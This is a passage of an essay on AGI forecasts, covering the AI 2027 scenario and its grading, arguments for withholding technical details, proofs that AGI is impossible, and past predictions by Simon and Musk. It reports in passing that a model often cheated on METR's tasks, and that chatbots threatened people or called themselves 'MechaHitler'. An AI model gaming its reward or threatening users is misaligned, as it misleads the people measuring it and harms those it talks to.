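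The answer to the second question can affect forecasts a good deal. Suppose you are 90% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough, but have no idea how much less would do. You could spread the 90% evenly over the twelve factors of ten, which puts 7.5% on each. If companies then increase their computing power a millionfold, or six factors of ten, this gives a 45% chance of success by the end of that increase, even without new ideas.

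A reader objected to this step because the designs were made for a trillionfold increase and so are little evidence about a thousandfold one. Someone could accept all the designs and still put nearly all of the 90% on the last few factors. The reply was that someone who rules out the largest amounts should spread the probability they took from those over all the rest. This is reasonable if they had no view about the smaller amounts before, but it gives someone who already thought them hopeless no reason to change their mind.

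Another reader complained that Kokotajlo's numbers sounded big but gave no sense of scale. One design improves a collection of language-model programs by trial and selection, and tests them 100 million times in each run, but nobody knows how many tests it would take to produce something as capable as a person. Altman's formula has the same gap, but it was easier to find in Kokotajlo's design because he had given a number that someone could ask about.

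Kokotajlo later listed ways in which even a trillionfold increase in computing power might not be enough. For example, larger models might stop improving for a reason nobody yet understands. We are unlikely ever to test this directly, because researchers have nothing close to a trillion times the computing power of 2020, and they have also developed new ideas since then. If they build AGI with far less computing power, those ideas may be part of the reason. The post is best understood as a way for two people to find out where they disagree.

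### AI 2027 and its grades

Four years later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made checkable predictions in *AI 2027*. They complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they wrote a story with specific dates about an imaginary company, OpenBrain. Its AIs take over programming early in 2027 and then speed up the company's research until it has superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which people slow AI development down and one in which they keep racing.

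A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and its authors presented it as one of many possible futures. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of possible futures are slower. A reader who remembers only the story could easily think its authors expected all of it to happen on schedule.

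As a method for building AGI, the story is fairly specific about how a company would use AI programmers to speed up its own research, but less specific about what follows. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AIs help make two breakthroughs, one of which lets a model think and remember without putting its thoughts into words. Researchers were already working on such ideas, but the story can only sketch how to make them work. Outsiders couldn't build such a model from the story, though they can check whether something like these breakthroughs happens by that date.

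In February 2026, the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each number a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Here are some of the predictions:

| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
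| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score rose 2.5 points from 72%, when the authors had expected it to rise 13. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. In July 2026 they revised this to "more like 75%".

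They used the pace to adjust their dates. In the story, the period from automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Using 75% instead gives about 28 to 44 months, or August 2027 to December 2028. This method assumes one number can describe the speed of everything in the story, including breakthroughs nobody has made yet. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

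Even with predictions this precise, the grade depends on how their scores are combined. The 65% comes from averaging over categories. The average of all 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought less important than what AI systems could do.

The prediction about how much AI speeds up research software did especially badly, with a pace of 17%. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the project said this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They had misjudged that starting point, which was itself a guess, more than the rate of change. Unlike a company's revenue, neither could be looked up on a public chart.

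Publishing a model and a graph also let people see a mistake in them. By early 2026, the time horizon that METR measures at 80% reliability was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. If they had written only that AI agents would "soon" do much longer tasks, both versions would have looked correct.

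Parts of the story were too vague to grade well. It predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", which its authors later counted as correct. One reader pointed out that the story never said how often, and said he had imagined retraining every day or week. The story also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots threatened people without prompting. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly encouraged it, and a footnote excluded incidents that users cause, so its authors weren't sure whether to count this one.

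The authors graded themselves more harshly than at least one outsider did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, about a month late. The story came out at the beginning of April, so events took six months to cover what it describes in five, a pace of about 83%. The review warns that these were the easiest predictions to check. They were also the nearest, and much of what they described was already under way. A good grade for 2025 is therefore weak evidence of whether AI will take over its own development in 2027.

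Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checks a later part of the story. The story and the trend in METR's measurements both imply that AI should by now be able to complete very long tasks. Naam compared this with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that it completed much shorter ones. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the story implied. He suspects that tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. A defender of the story could answer that it forecast METR's measure, not office work. But what matters for AGI is whether AI can do the research, so if METR's measure no longer tracks that ability, it is less useful than hoped.

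Other evidence points the opposite way. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

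Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. They all now think an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this is somewhat less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying about their own speed.

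A forecast that moves this far on one report depends on that report being right, and the public can check very little of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. METR's estimate puts Anthropic ahead of the story, but outsiders can't see which steps Anthropic has taken to get there.

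## Reasons for not giving specifics

Anthropic hid part of METR's evidence because rivals could use the details to go faster. People who won't describe a route to AGI often give a similar reason. Others say they don't need to describe one, because training will find it or the trend is already clear. Some also complain that critics never have to be as precise as the people they criticise.

### Obstacles that people agreed not to name

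Conjecture's staff asked readers who believed there were major obstacles to AGI to say so, "but please do not state what those obstacles are". They didn't explain why, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave a reason in the comments: "If you're wrong, why talk? If you're right, you're accelerating the end." He added that people who can't save their families should at least not help to kill them.

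But people who are wrong have a good reason to give specifics, since others can then correct them. If several researchers believe in the same imaginary obstacle and none of them names it, they will all keep thinking they have more time than they do.

Naming a real obstacle brings AGI closer only if the people building it would otherwise have missed the obstacle or noticed it later. One reader thought they were bound to run into it. Another replied that people often don't recognise a problem they keep running into, and that stating it clearly can be a large part of solving it. A third gave chess as an example of misdirected effort, since researchers worked hard on it and might have learned more from a different problem.

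The case for withholding specifics also depends on who would read them. One commenter warned that anyone could read the forum, and another replied that academics and engineers generally didn't. The reader who had worked in AI since 1979 kept his obstacle secret until someone else published a long article about it. Companies were already working on the problem by then, so his silence is very unlikely to have delayed anyone.

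The request also had drawbacks. One reader said it created "an unhealthy epistemic environment", and pointed out that the same post urged people to question others and not to trust blindly. Someone who thinks AGI is near can give all their reasons, while someone who disagrees has to leave out the best one. If ten researchers each say they know of an obstacle, nobody else can tell whether they all mean the same one.

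I think Yudkowsky's argument works better for solutions than for obstacles. A new way to give models a lasting memory might save a company years of work, and one commenter sensibly advised anyone with such an idea to take it privately to someone they trust. Saying that models lack a lasting memory gives away much less, because anyone who uses them can see it.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever declined to say how researchers would have to change training to make machines learn as people do. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, he said he had "a lot of opinions", but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Davies complained that this left the public with nothing to judge. Sutskever did not mention any danger, and the obvious explanation for his silence is commercial. Investors had put billions of dollars into his company largely because they hoped he had ideas that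 others didn't.

A company with a brilliant idea would refuse to describe it, but a company with no idea might also refuse, to seem secretive. The refusal is about equally likely in both cases, so it should hardly change our minds about whether the company has an idea. Sutskever also claimed to have opinions, not a finished method, so even if he had disclosed everything, we might not have learned how to build general intelligence.

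### What people can show without giving the method away

Someone with a secret can still estimate how long the work will take, as a commenter under Conjecture's post proposed, but these estimates are hard to combine. Suppose three people each know of an obstacle and expect overcoming it to take two, three and four years respectively. If the obstacles are different and researchers have to overcome them one after another, they will need nine years. If they can work on all of them at once, or if the three people are thinking of the same obstacle, about four years may be enough.

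A bet requires the two sides to agree on an outcome but not on a method. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 should think they have more than a 25% chance of winning. If the bet is about the end of the world, the pessimist can't collect afterwards, so the optimist has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped people out by 2030. That is about 5.5% interest a year after inflation. Someone who needed a loan might accept those terms without believing that the world would end, so a small bet like this is only weak evidence of what people believe.

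Solving problems that other people set is more convincing. In 1535 the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, which proved that he had a method for solving certain cubic equations without revealing it. This worked because solutions to such equations are hard to find but easy to check. An AI company can show in the same way what its present model can do, but not that it knows how to build a later one.

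People can seal a prediction to prove later that they made it before a certain date. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler an anagram recording his discovery that Saturn looked like three bodies, which he wasn't ready to announce. Kepler rearranged the letters into a Latin sentence about two moons of Mars. An anagram with two solutions is a poor seal because its author can choose between them later.

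A cryptographic hash function solves this problem. It turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 letters and digits for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that share a string. So a forecaster can publish the string today and the text in five years, and anyone can then run the function on the text to check that it gives the published string.

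The forecaster should add a long random number to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, if the prediction is just "AGI in March 2028", a rival can find it by hashing the same sentence with every month of the next fifty years, which takes only 600 attempts. The forecaster should also say how many predictions they have sealed and when they will open them all, because sealing a hundred and opening only the one that came true would show nothing.

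If OpenAI had published a hash of its plan in January 2025, we could one day compare the plan with how somebody actually built AGI. That would help distinguish knowing how to build it from succeeding by luck. But a hash wouldn't make a vague plan specific, and until OpenAI revealed the plan, we would have no more reason to believe Altman than we do now.

To give an answer before then, a company can let outsiders read the plan in private, as Anthropic did when METR investigated how it was using AI in research. The reviewers could report that the plan deals with lasting memory, for example, without saying how. Everyone else still has to trust them, and it matters who chose them, what they could see and who decided what to redact. Even honest reviewers could be wrong about a plan that nobody has tried.

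### When training does the designing

Someone who writes tax software has to know the tax rules. The developers of a language model don't write rules for translating French, and most couldn't. They build a network with billions of adjustable numbers and a formula, called the loss, that measures how badly it does on examples. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times:

new θ = θ − η∇*L*(θ)

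Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, *L* is the loss, ∇*L*(θ) is the direction that increases the loss fastest, and η is the step size. Each step moves the numbers a little in the opposite direction. The trained network may translate French very well even though nobody can explain in detail how.

Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that reliable technology in other fields has typically come from theoretical understanding, while AI has advanced mostly through repeated attempts to improve performance. So a critic who wants to know exactly how a future AGI will think is asking for something that the makers of today's systems didn't need. But a developer who relies on training still has to specify several other things:

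- **What to search:** the kind of network, and how large it is.
- **What to reward:** a rule that a computer can apply to every attempt.
- **What to learn from:** the text, games or workplaces that will supply the experience.
- **How long to search:** how much computing power and time the company can afford.
- **When to stop:** a test of whether the search has found what they wanted.

The developer also needs a reason to expect the search to succeed within that budget.

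Developers with a vague goal still have to choose a specific reward. A computer can't calculate how far a network is from "general intelligence", so they reward something else, such as predicting the next word or writing code that passes tests. They then have to explain why a system that gets very good at this will also become generally intelligent. The system may learn to cheat instead, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did on METR's tasks.

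Evolution, which produced human intelligence, is the best example of a search that worked without a definition. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, accepts that people could in principle repeat this on a computer. But he thinks a first attempt would probably produce nothing of interest, and that shortcuts to save computing power would tend to cut off routes that evolution depended on. He thinks people would have to understand much more before such a search could work.

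Kokotajlo suggested animal breeding as a better comparison, since breeders produced faster horses for centuries without knowing any genetics. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders started with animals that evolution had already refined, and AI developers have no such minds to start from. He compared expecting AGI to come because nothing seems to prevent it with expecting a bridge to stand because nobody can see why it would fall.

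Another commenter objected that AI developers don't start from scratch either, because they can train on a vast amount of human writing. Benson-Tilsen answered that the writing doesn't directly reveal how people think. He compared using it for that purpose to working out how a metal-casting machine works from changes in the prices of goods, which he said might be possible but isn't a good way to find out. Language models have nevertheless learned far more from text than most people expected, so it's unclear how much text can reveal about how people think.

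### When a trend is enough

A forecaster can predict next year's AI systems from measurements of past ones without explaining how any of them work. Babylonian astronomers knew that similar lunar eclipses return after about 18 years and 11 days, and they used this to predict eclipses without knowing what causes them. In 1693 Edmond Halley calculated annuity prices from a table of deaths in one city, when nobody knew what most of those people had died of.

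The forecaster does need a reason to think that whatever produced the trend will continue. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but slows as it approaches a ceiling, *L*. One common formula for its size after *t* years is

*x* = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2^(−*t*))

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| After 10 years | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

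After three years, small measurement errors could easily hide the differences. A forecaster could use the data to predict the fourth year but would learn very little from it about the tenth, when it matters most whether there is a ceiling.

Sometimes we can tell that the cause of a trend will run out. If training a model costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, then after ten years it will be $59 trillion, roughly half of what the world now produces in a year. Anyone who extends the trend that far has to say what will replace the extra money. Jet aircraft reached a limit of this kind. Their speed record rose greatly in the thirty years after the Second World War, but the record set by an American spy plane in 1976 still stands, largely because few people wanted to pay for anything faster.

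The trend also has to be in the right quantity. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject rising benchmark scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. They argue that developers have trained models on some of the questions, that other questions are faulty and that companies tune their systems to the tests. These are good reasons to discount many scores, but they don't apply equally to all of them. For example, a company can't train a model on questions written after the model is finished.

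Benson-Tilsen distrusts trends in anything as broad as "capabilities". He asks what we would have concluded if we had looked at the invention of search engines in the same way. Computers couldn't write a poem, and then a few keystrokes brought up an excellent one. This looks like a giant leap towards human intelligence if you forget that a person wrote the poem. Trends are safest over short periods and for narrow quantities, such as the length of a software task that a model can complete.

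Even a perfectly reliable trend supports only a forecast of general intelligence, not a claim to know how to build it, just as the Babylonians could predict eclipses without being able to cause them.

### Demands that only one side has to meet

In *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the American West. Whenever a rancher catches him, he explains that everything constantly changes, so this can't be the cow the rancher owned. But when he puts his own money in a bank, he expects to get it back. Alexander complains that people apply a very strict standard to a claim they dislike and forget it when they need a similar claim themselves.

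It is inconsistent to dismiss all talk of AGI because nobody has defined it, and then state as a fact that language models don't "really understand" anything. The statement about the models may be true, but if a claim about general intelligence means nothing without a definition, so does a claim about real understanding.

Still, doubters don't always owe as much detail as believers. Someone who says "I'm not convinced that OpenAI can do this" only needs to find the evidence weak, whereas Altman says he knows how. The burden is more equal when the doubter also makes a strong claim, such as that no machine will ever think.

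At a talk in Princeton in 1948, someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first modern computers, replied that if the questioner would say "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that would do it. Jaynes, who was there, recalls the exchange in *Probability Theory* (2003), but the book came out 55 years later, so the wording may not be exact.

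The reply works against people who keep the task vague so that no machine can ever be said to have done it. As a promise, it depends on what "precisely" covers. If the questioner has to describe every step, von Neumann can certainly keep his word, because turning exact steps into a program is simply programming. If a precise goal is enough, the promise is false. "Decide whether any given program will ever stop" is perfectly precise, but Turing had already shown that no machine can always do it. (That's no comfort to people who think humans are special, since there is no sign that we can do it either.)

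Jaynes takes it in the first way. He writes that, in principle, the only operations a machine can't perform are those that we can't describe in detail or that would never finish. The first exception has since turned out to be much smaller than he thought. Nobody can describe in detail how to recognise a friend's face, but a network can learn to do it from photographs. We still need to be able to tell whether it got the right person, but that is much easier.

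In 2023, Benson-Tilsen wrote that AGI probably wasn't close, giving it a 3% to 10% chance in the next ten to fifteen years. A reader then made von Neumann's demand, asking what a language model could do within three years that would make him expect AGI much sooner. He answered that the model would have to understand things deeply, for instance by finding new analogies and reshaping its ideas to fit new facts. He admitted that he grasped the idea of understanding "at most pre-theoretically, certainly not explicitly", and that not just any analogy would impress him.

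Benson-Tilsen did try to be more exact. He suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and testing whether the model could then learn to answer questions about it from a few examples. (Angular momentum is a measure of rotation, and it explains why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms.) He said he would be surprised if the model could. Another commenter later predicted that a good model would succeed, and asked whether this was the kind of test he had in mind. Benson-Tilsen looked into the history and concluded that his example was confused. The experimenters would also have to remove later ideas that depend on angular momentum, and he couldn't say whether they should remove some of the mathematics now used to describe it.

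He resisted such tests because a model could pass one without showing what he cared about. If he said he would be impressed by a model that learned from far less data, someone could train a small model to copy a large one and announce that it had needed hardly any data. If he then objected, people would accuse him of changing his criteria. He also pointed out that we constantly rely on judgements we can't define, such as whether a defendant meant to do something.

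This is all reasonable, and a company trying to build AGI could say the same. If it is fair for Benson-Tilsen to say that you can tell these systems don't understand, Altman can also say that you'll be able to tell when a system is generally intelligent. Neither remark would help someone who looks at the same machine and disagrees.

A reader found a better test of Benson-Tilsen's view by turning it into a prediction that language models would not produce, within three years, a useful new concept that more than a tenth of the people in any field adopted. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, except for uninteresting cases in which a model only helped someone find such a concept. Judges would still have to decide how much help is too much, but they could do that without a theory of understanding.

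### A proof that AGI is out of reach

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to show formally that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no computer could solve large cases. For example, if each extra bit doubles the work, a problem of 300 bits takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

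Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their argument and disputes it. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. Her task is to find a program, *A*, of limited length that behaves enough like a person:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

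- *s* is a situation, which she draws at random from a distribution called *D*, and *n* is its size in bits.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*.
- |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance of getting it right by guessing.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

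This requirement is weak. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation, a random guess is human-like 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The engineer's method doesn't always have to find such a program, only reasonably often. If this is intractable, building a convincing imitation of a person surely is too.

To show that it is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues suppose that the engineer has a fast learning method and use it to solve a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable:

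1. The puzzle supplies pairs of data, each with a string of bits, *x*, and a single bit, *y*. Either some short program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.
2. Give the pairs to the learning method, as if *x* were a situation and *y* a behaviour.
3. Try the program it produces on new pairs. If it beats a coin, the first possibility must be true. If the method keeps failing to produce a program that does, the second almost certainly is.

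A fast way to learn human behaviour would therefore be a fast way to solve the puzzle. Since computer scientists believe no such way exists, the learning method can't exist either.

Guerzhoy objects that *D* changes meaning in the second step. At first it is the distribution of human situations and behaviour, but in the puzzle it can be any distribution that a computer can quickly sample from. A method might learn very well from what people do and still not solve the puzzle, because it fails on the puzzle's data.

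This matters because human behaviour has a lot of structure. People who play chess make legal moves, for example, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. The puzzle's data need not have any structure that a learner could use. A cryptographic hash function might produce *y* from *x*. Such functions are useful for sealing predictions because nobody can find a pattern in their output. If the theorem is about a method that must learn from every such distribution, the proof can be valid, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

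To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no computer can learn to label the photographs. But in 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues trained a network that labelled them well. The argument would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is easy.

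Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by describing the distribution of human behaviour exactly and showing that this particular distribution is too hard to learn. They would first have to define "human-like" precisely. Critics ask AI companies for the same definition, but the proof needs it more, because a company can build a machine and see what it does without defining the term, while a mathematician can't prove a theorem about a distribution that nobody has specified.

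They would also have to allow for the assumptions that developers build into a network, called inductive biases. The network of 2012, for instance, looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. No assumption helps with every possible set of data, but the right one can make a particular set much easier to learn. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find good enough assumptions for AGI, and claims only that nobody has proved they can't.

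A more modest version of the theorem may be correct. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website that reported on a talk by van Rooij, learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That would be a fair reply to anyone who says a computer can learn anything given enough data, who would then have to explain why human behaviour is one of the things it can learn in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is.

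Landgrebe and Smith also call AGI mathematically impossible, for a different reason. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. Even if that is true, a machine may not need such a model to do what people do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without being able to predict his moves. Landgrebe and Smith's central claim is that no achievable model can perform "cognitive behaviour" in open-ended environments, where the past is a poor guide to the future. Most workplaces are somewhat open-ended, so to make the claim testable they would have to say how open-ended an environment must be, and what a machine would have to do there to prove them wrong.

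## How past claims of a solution in hand turned out

Altman says that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can build it. Researchers have said since the 1950s that they were close to making machines think, and critics have disputed this since the 1960s. Many of these claims are now old enough to check. The table compares eight claims by whether the people who made them defined the goal, gave a method and set a date. One claim, about the atomic bomb, is included for comparison.

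| Claim | Goal defined? | Method given? | Date? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is possible (1941) | Yes | Yes, in outline | End of 1943 | It worked in August 1945 |
| A summer project will bring a significant advance in AI (1955) | Loosely | Partly | Summer 1956 | Most of the problems took decades |
| A computer will be chess champion (1957) | Yes | Partly | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
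| Digital computers may be near their limit (1965) | No | Not needed | None | Right about the next few years, wrong later |
| Autonomous driving is basically solved (2016) | Mostly | Barely | Mid-2018 | Driverless taxis work in some cities in 2026 |
| AI will do better than radiologists (2016) | Loosely | Yes | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Radiologists use AI and are still in demand |
| Larger language models will keep improving (2020) | Only as a measure of error | Yes | None | They did |
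| AI agents may change what companies produce (2025) | No | No | 2025 | Agents spread, but their effect is unclear |

### The founders of AI

The four organisers of the Dartmouth project were as expert as anyone could have been in 1955. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were mathematicians who studied thought and neural networks, Nathaniel Rochester had designed a computer that IBM mass-produced, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. *AI prediction case study 1*, a blog post by Armstrong, quotes their starting conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it.

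Critics of AI companies often ask for a precise description of intelligence. The Dartmouth organisers planned to produce one, but the plan didn't help them much. Training eventually produced machines that used language well, without such a description. The organisers' conjecture could still be true, since it was only that a description is possible in principle.

The Dartmouth organisers predicted a significant advance on "one or more" of their problems, a weaker claim than people usually remember. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came that summer with a program that could prove theorems in logic. A defender could call that a significant advance, although most of the work on it had happened elsewhere. Armstrong and his colleagues judge the proposal by whether anyone had finished the tasks it listed, and by that standard it was badly wrong.

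One reader of Armstrong's post compared the proposal to a cost estimate for an industrial project, suspecting that the organisers had started from the time and money available and fitted the work to them. Another reader pointed out how weak the computers were. Rochester's machine had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, and did roughly 16,000 additions a second. In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that imitating human behaviour would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, some six billion times as many. His estimate is rough, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the machine was about six million times too slow.

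Simon was bolder the following year. In a 1957 talk that he wrote with Newell, he said that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that they would in time handle every kind of problem people do. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk. Simon claimed to have a method too, or at least "the elements of a theory" of how people solve problems by rules of thumb, though he admitted that very few programs yet used it. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

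- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon and Newell's first prediction, that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, had plainly failed by 1967, since everyone knows what beating the champion means. But having a clear goal hadn't helped them judge how hard it would be to reach. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the prediction, and it did so mostly by examining about 200 million positions a second, whereas Simon and Newell had hoped to make computers search selectively, as people do.

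The prediction about music is harder to judge, because by a generous critic's standards it had almost come true before Simon made it. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon said that a competent judge had found its music aesthetically interesting.

Rapaport and Simon (1998) exchanged emails about the predictions a year after Deep Blue's victory. Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He must have meant that they were right about the direction, since their ten-year deadline had passed three decades earlier. Forecasters often judge their own predictions generously. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to check the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. The volunteers found that he had done surprisingly well, but he had rated his own accuracy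 much higher.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A few well-known cases aren't enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched online for every prediction about AI made from 1950 to 2012. They found 257, of which 95 included a timeline for human-level AI.

Armstrong and colleagues found that over a third of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive gave a date 15 to 25 years away. This was true in every period, so the expected date kept moving. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come. Perhaps people choose about twenty years because it is near enough to interest others and far enough away that nobody will check soon. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

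Experts disagreed with each other about as much as other people did. If we leave out dates after 2100, the standard deviation of predicted dates for human-level AI was 26 years for experts and 27 years for everyone else. The experts' dates could still be closer to the truth on average, but we can't check that until people agree that human-level AI has arrived. If experts had special knowledge of the date, though, we would expect their answers to be closer together than other people's.

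A forecaster who said in 2010 that AI was 15 to 25 years away predicted it would arrive between 2025 and 2035. That may turn out to be right, but someone who predicts every year that AI is twenty years away will also be right once.

### "Basically a solved problem"

In March 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said of self-driving cars, "I view it as a solved problem." According to Fortune (2015), he thought highways were easy and city driving at 10 to 50 miles per hour was the tricky part. In December he said Tesla had "all the pieces" and only had to refine them and make sure they worked "across a huge number of environments", as Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Will Have Autonomous Cars In Two Years* reports. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem", a little unreliable only at 30 to 40 miles per hour in cities, and said complete autonomy was less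 than two years away. He added that regulators would take at least another year because they would want billions of miles of data, according to IndustryWeek's *Musk's Future* (2016).

Musk had defined his goal better than most people do. According to Electrek (2015), he meant a car that could do all the safety-critical driving for an entire trip, with a lower chance of an accident than a human driver. He didn't say where the trip could take place. In November 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company, announced that it was testing cars with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. That was within Musk's two years, but a car that works in a few suburbs isn't "complete autonomy". Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, so Musk's date was wrong on any reasonable reading.

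Waymo's robotaxi service has since expanded to 14 cities, Compton (2026) reported in September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. By December it was in 15 markets, and the company had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers about 1,020.

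These are Waymo's own numbers, for cities where it chose to operate. Even so, the difference is too large to be due to chance, and Waymo has probably met Musk's safety standard in those places. Regulators also let Waymo charge passengers long before it had billions of miles of data.

Some of the remaining difficulties are on freeways, which Musk had thought would be easy. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended paid freeway trips in every market, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Waymo still carried passengers through city streets, which Musk had thought tricky.

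Waymo still had to work out its business, too. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state regulator data that Waymo gave over 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Musk was right that computers could drive, but this is weaker support for "we have all the pieces", because someone can be right that a problem is nearly solved but wrong about who has the solution. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps, which Musk has long argued cars don't need. He had also dismissed Google as "not a car company".

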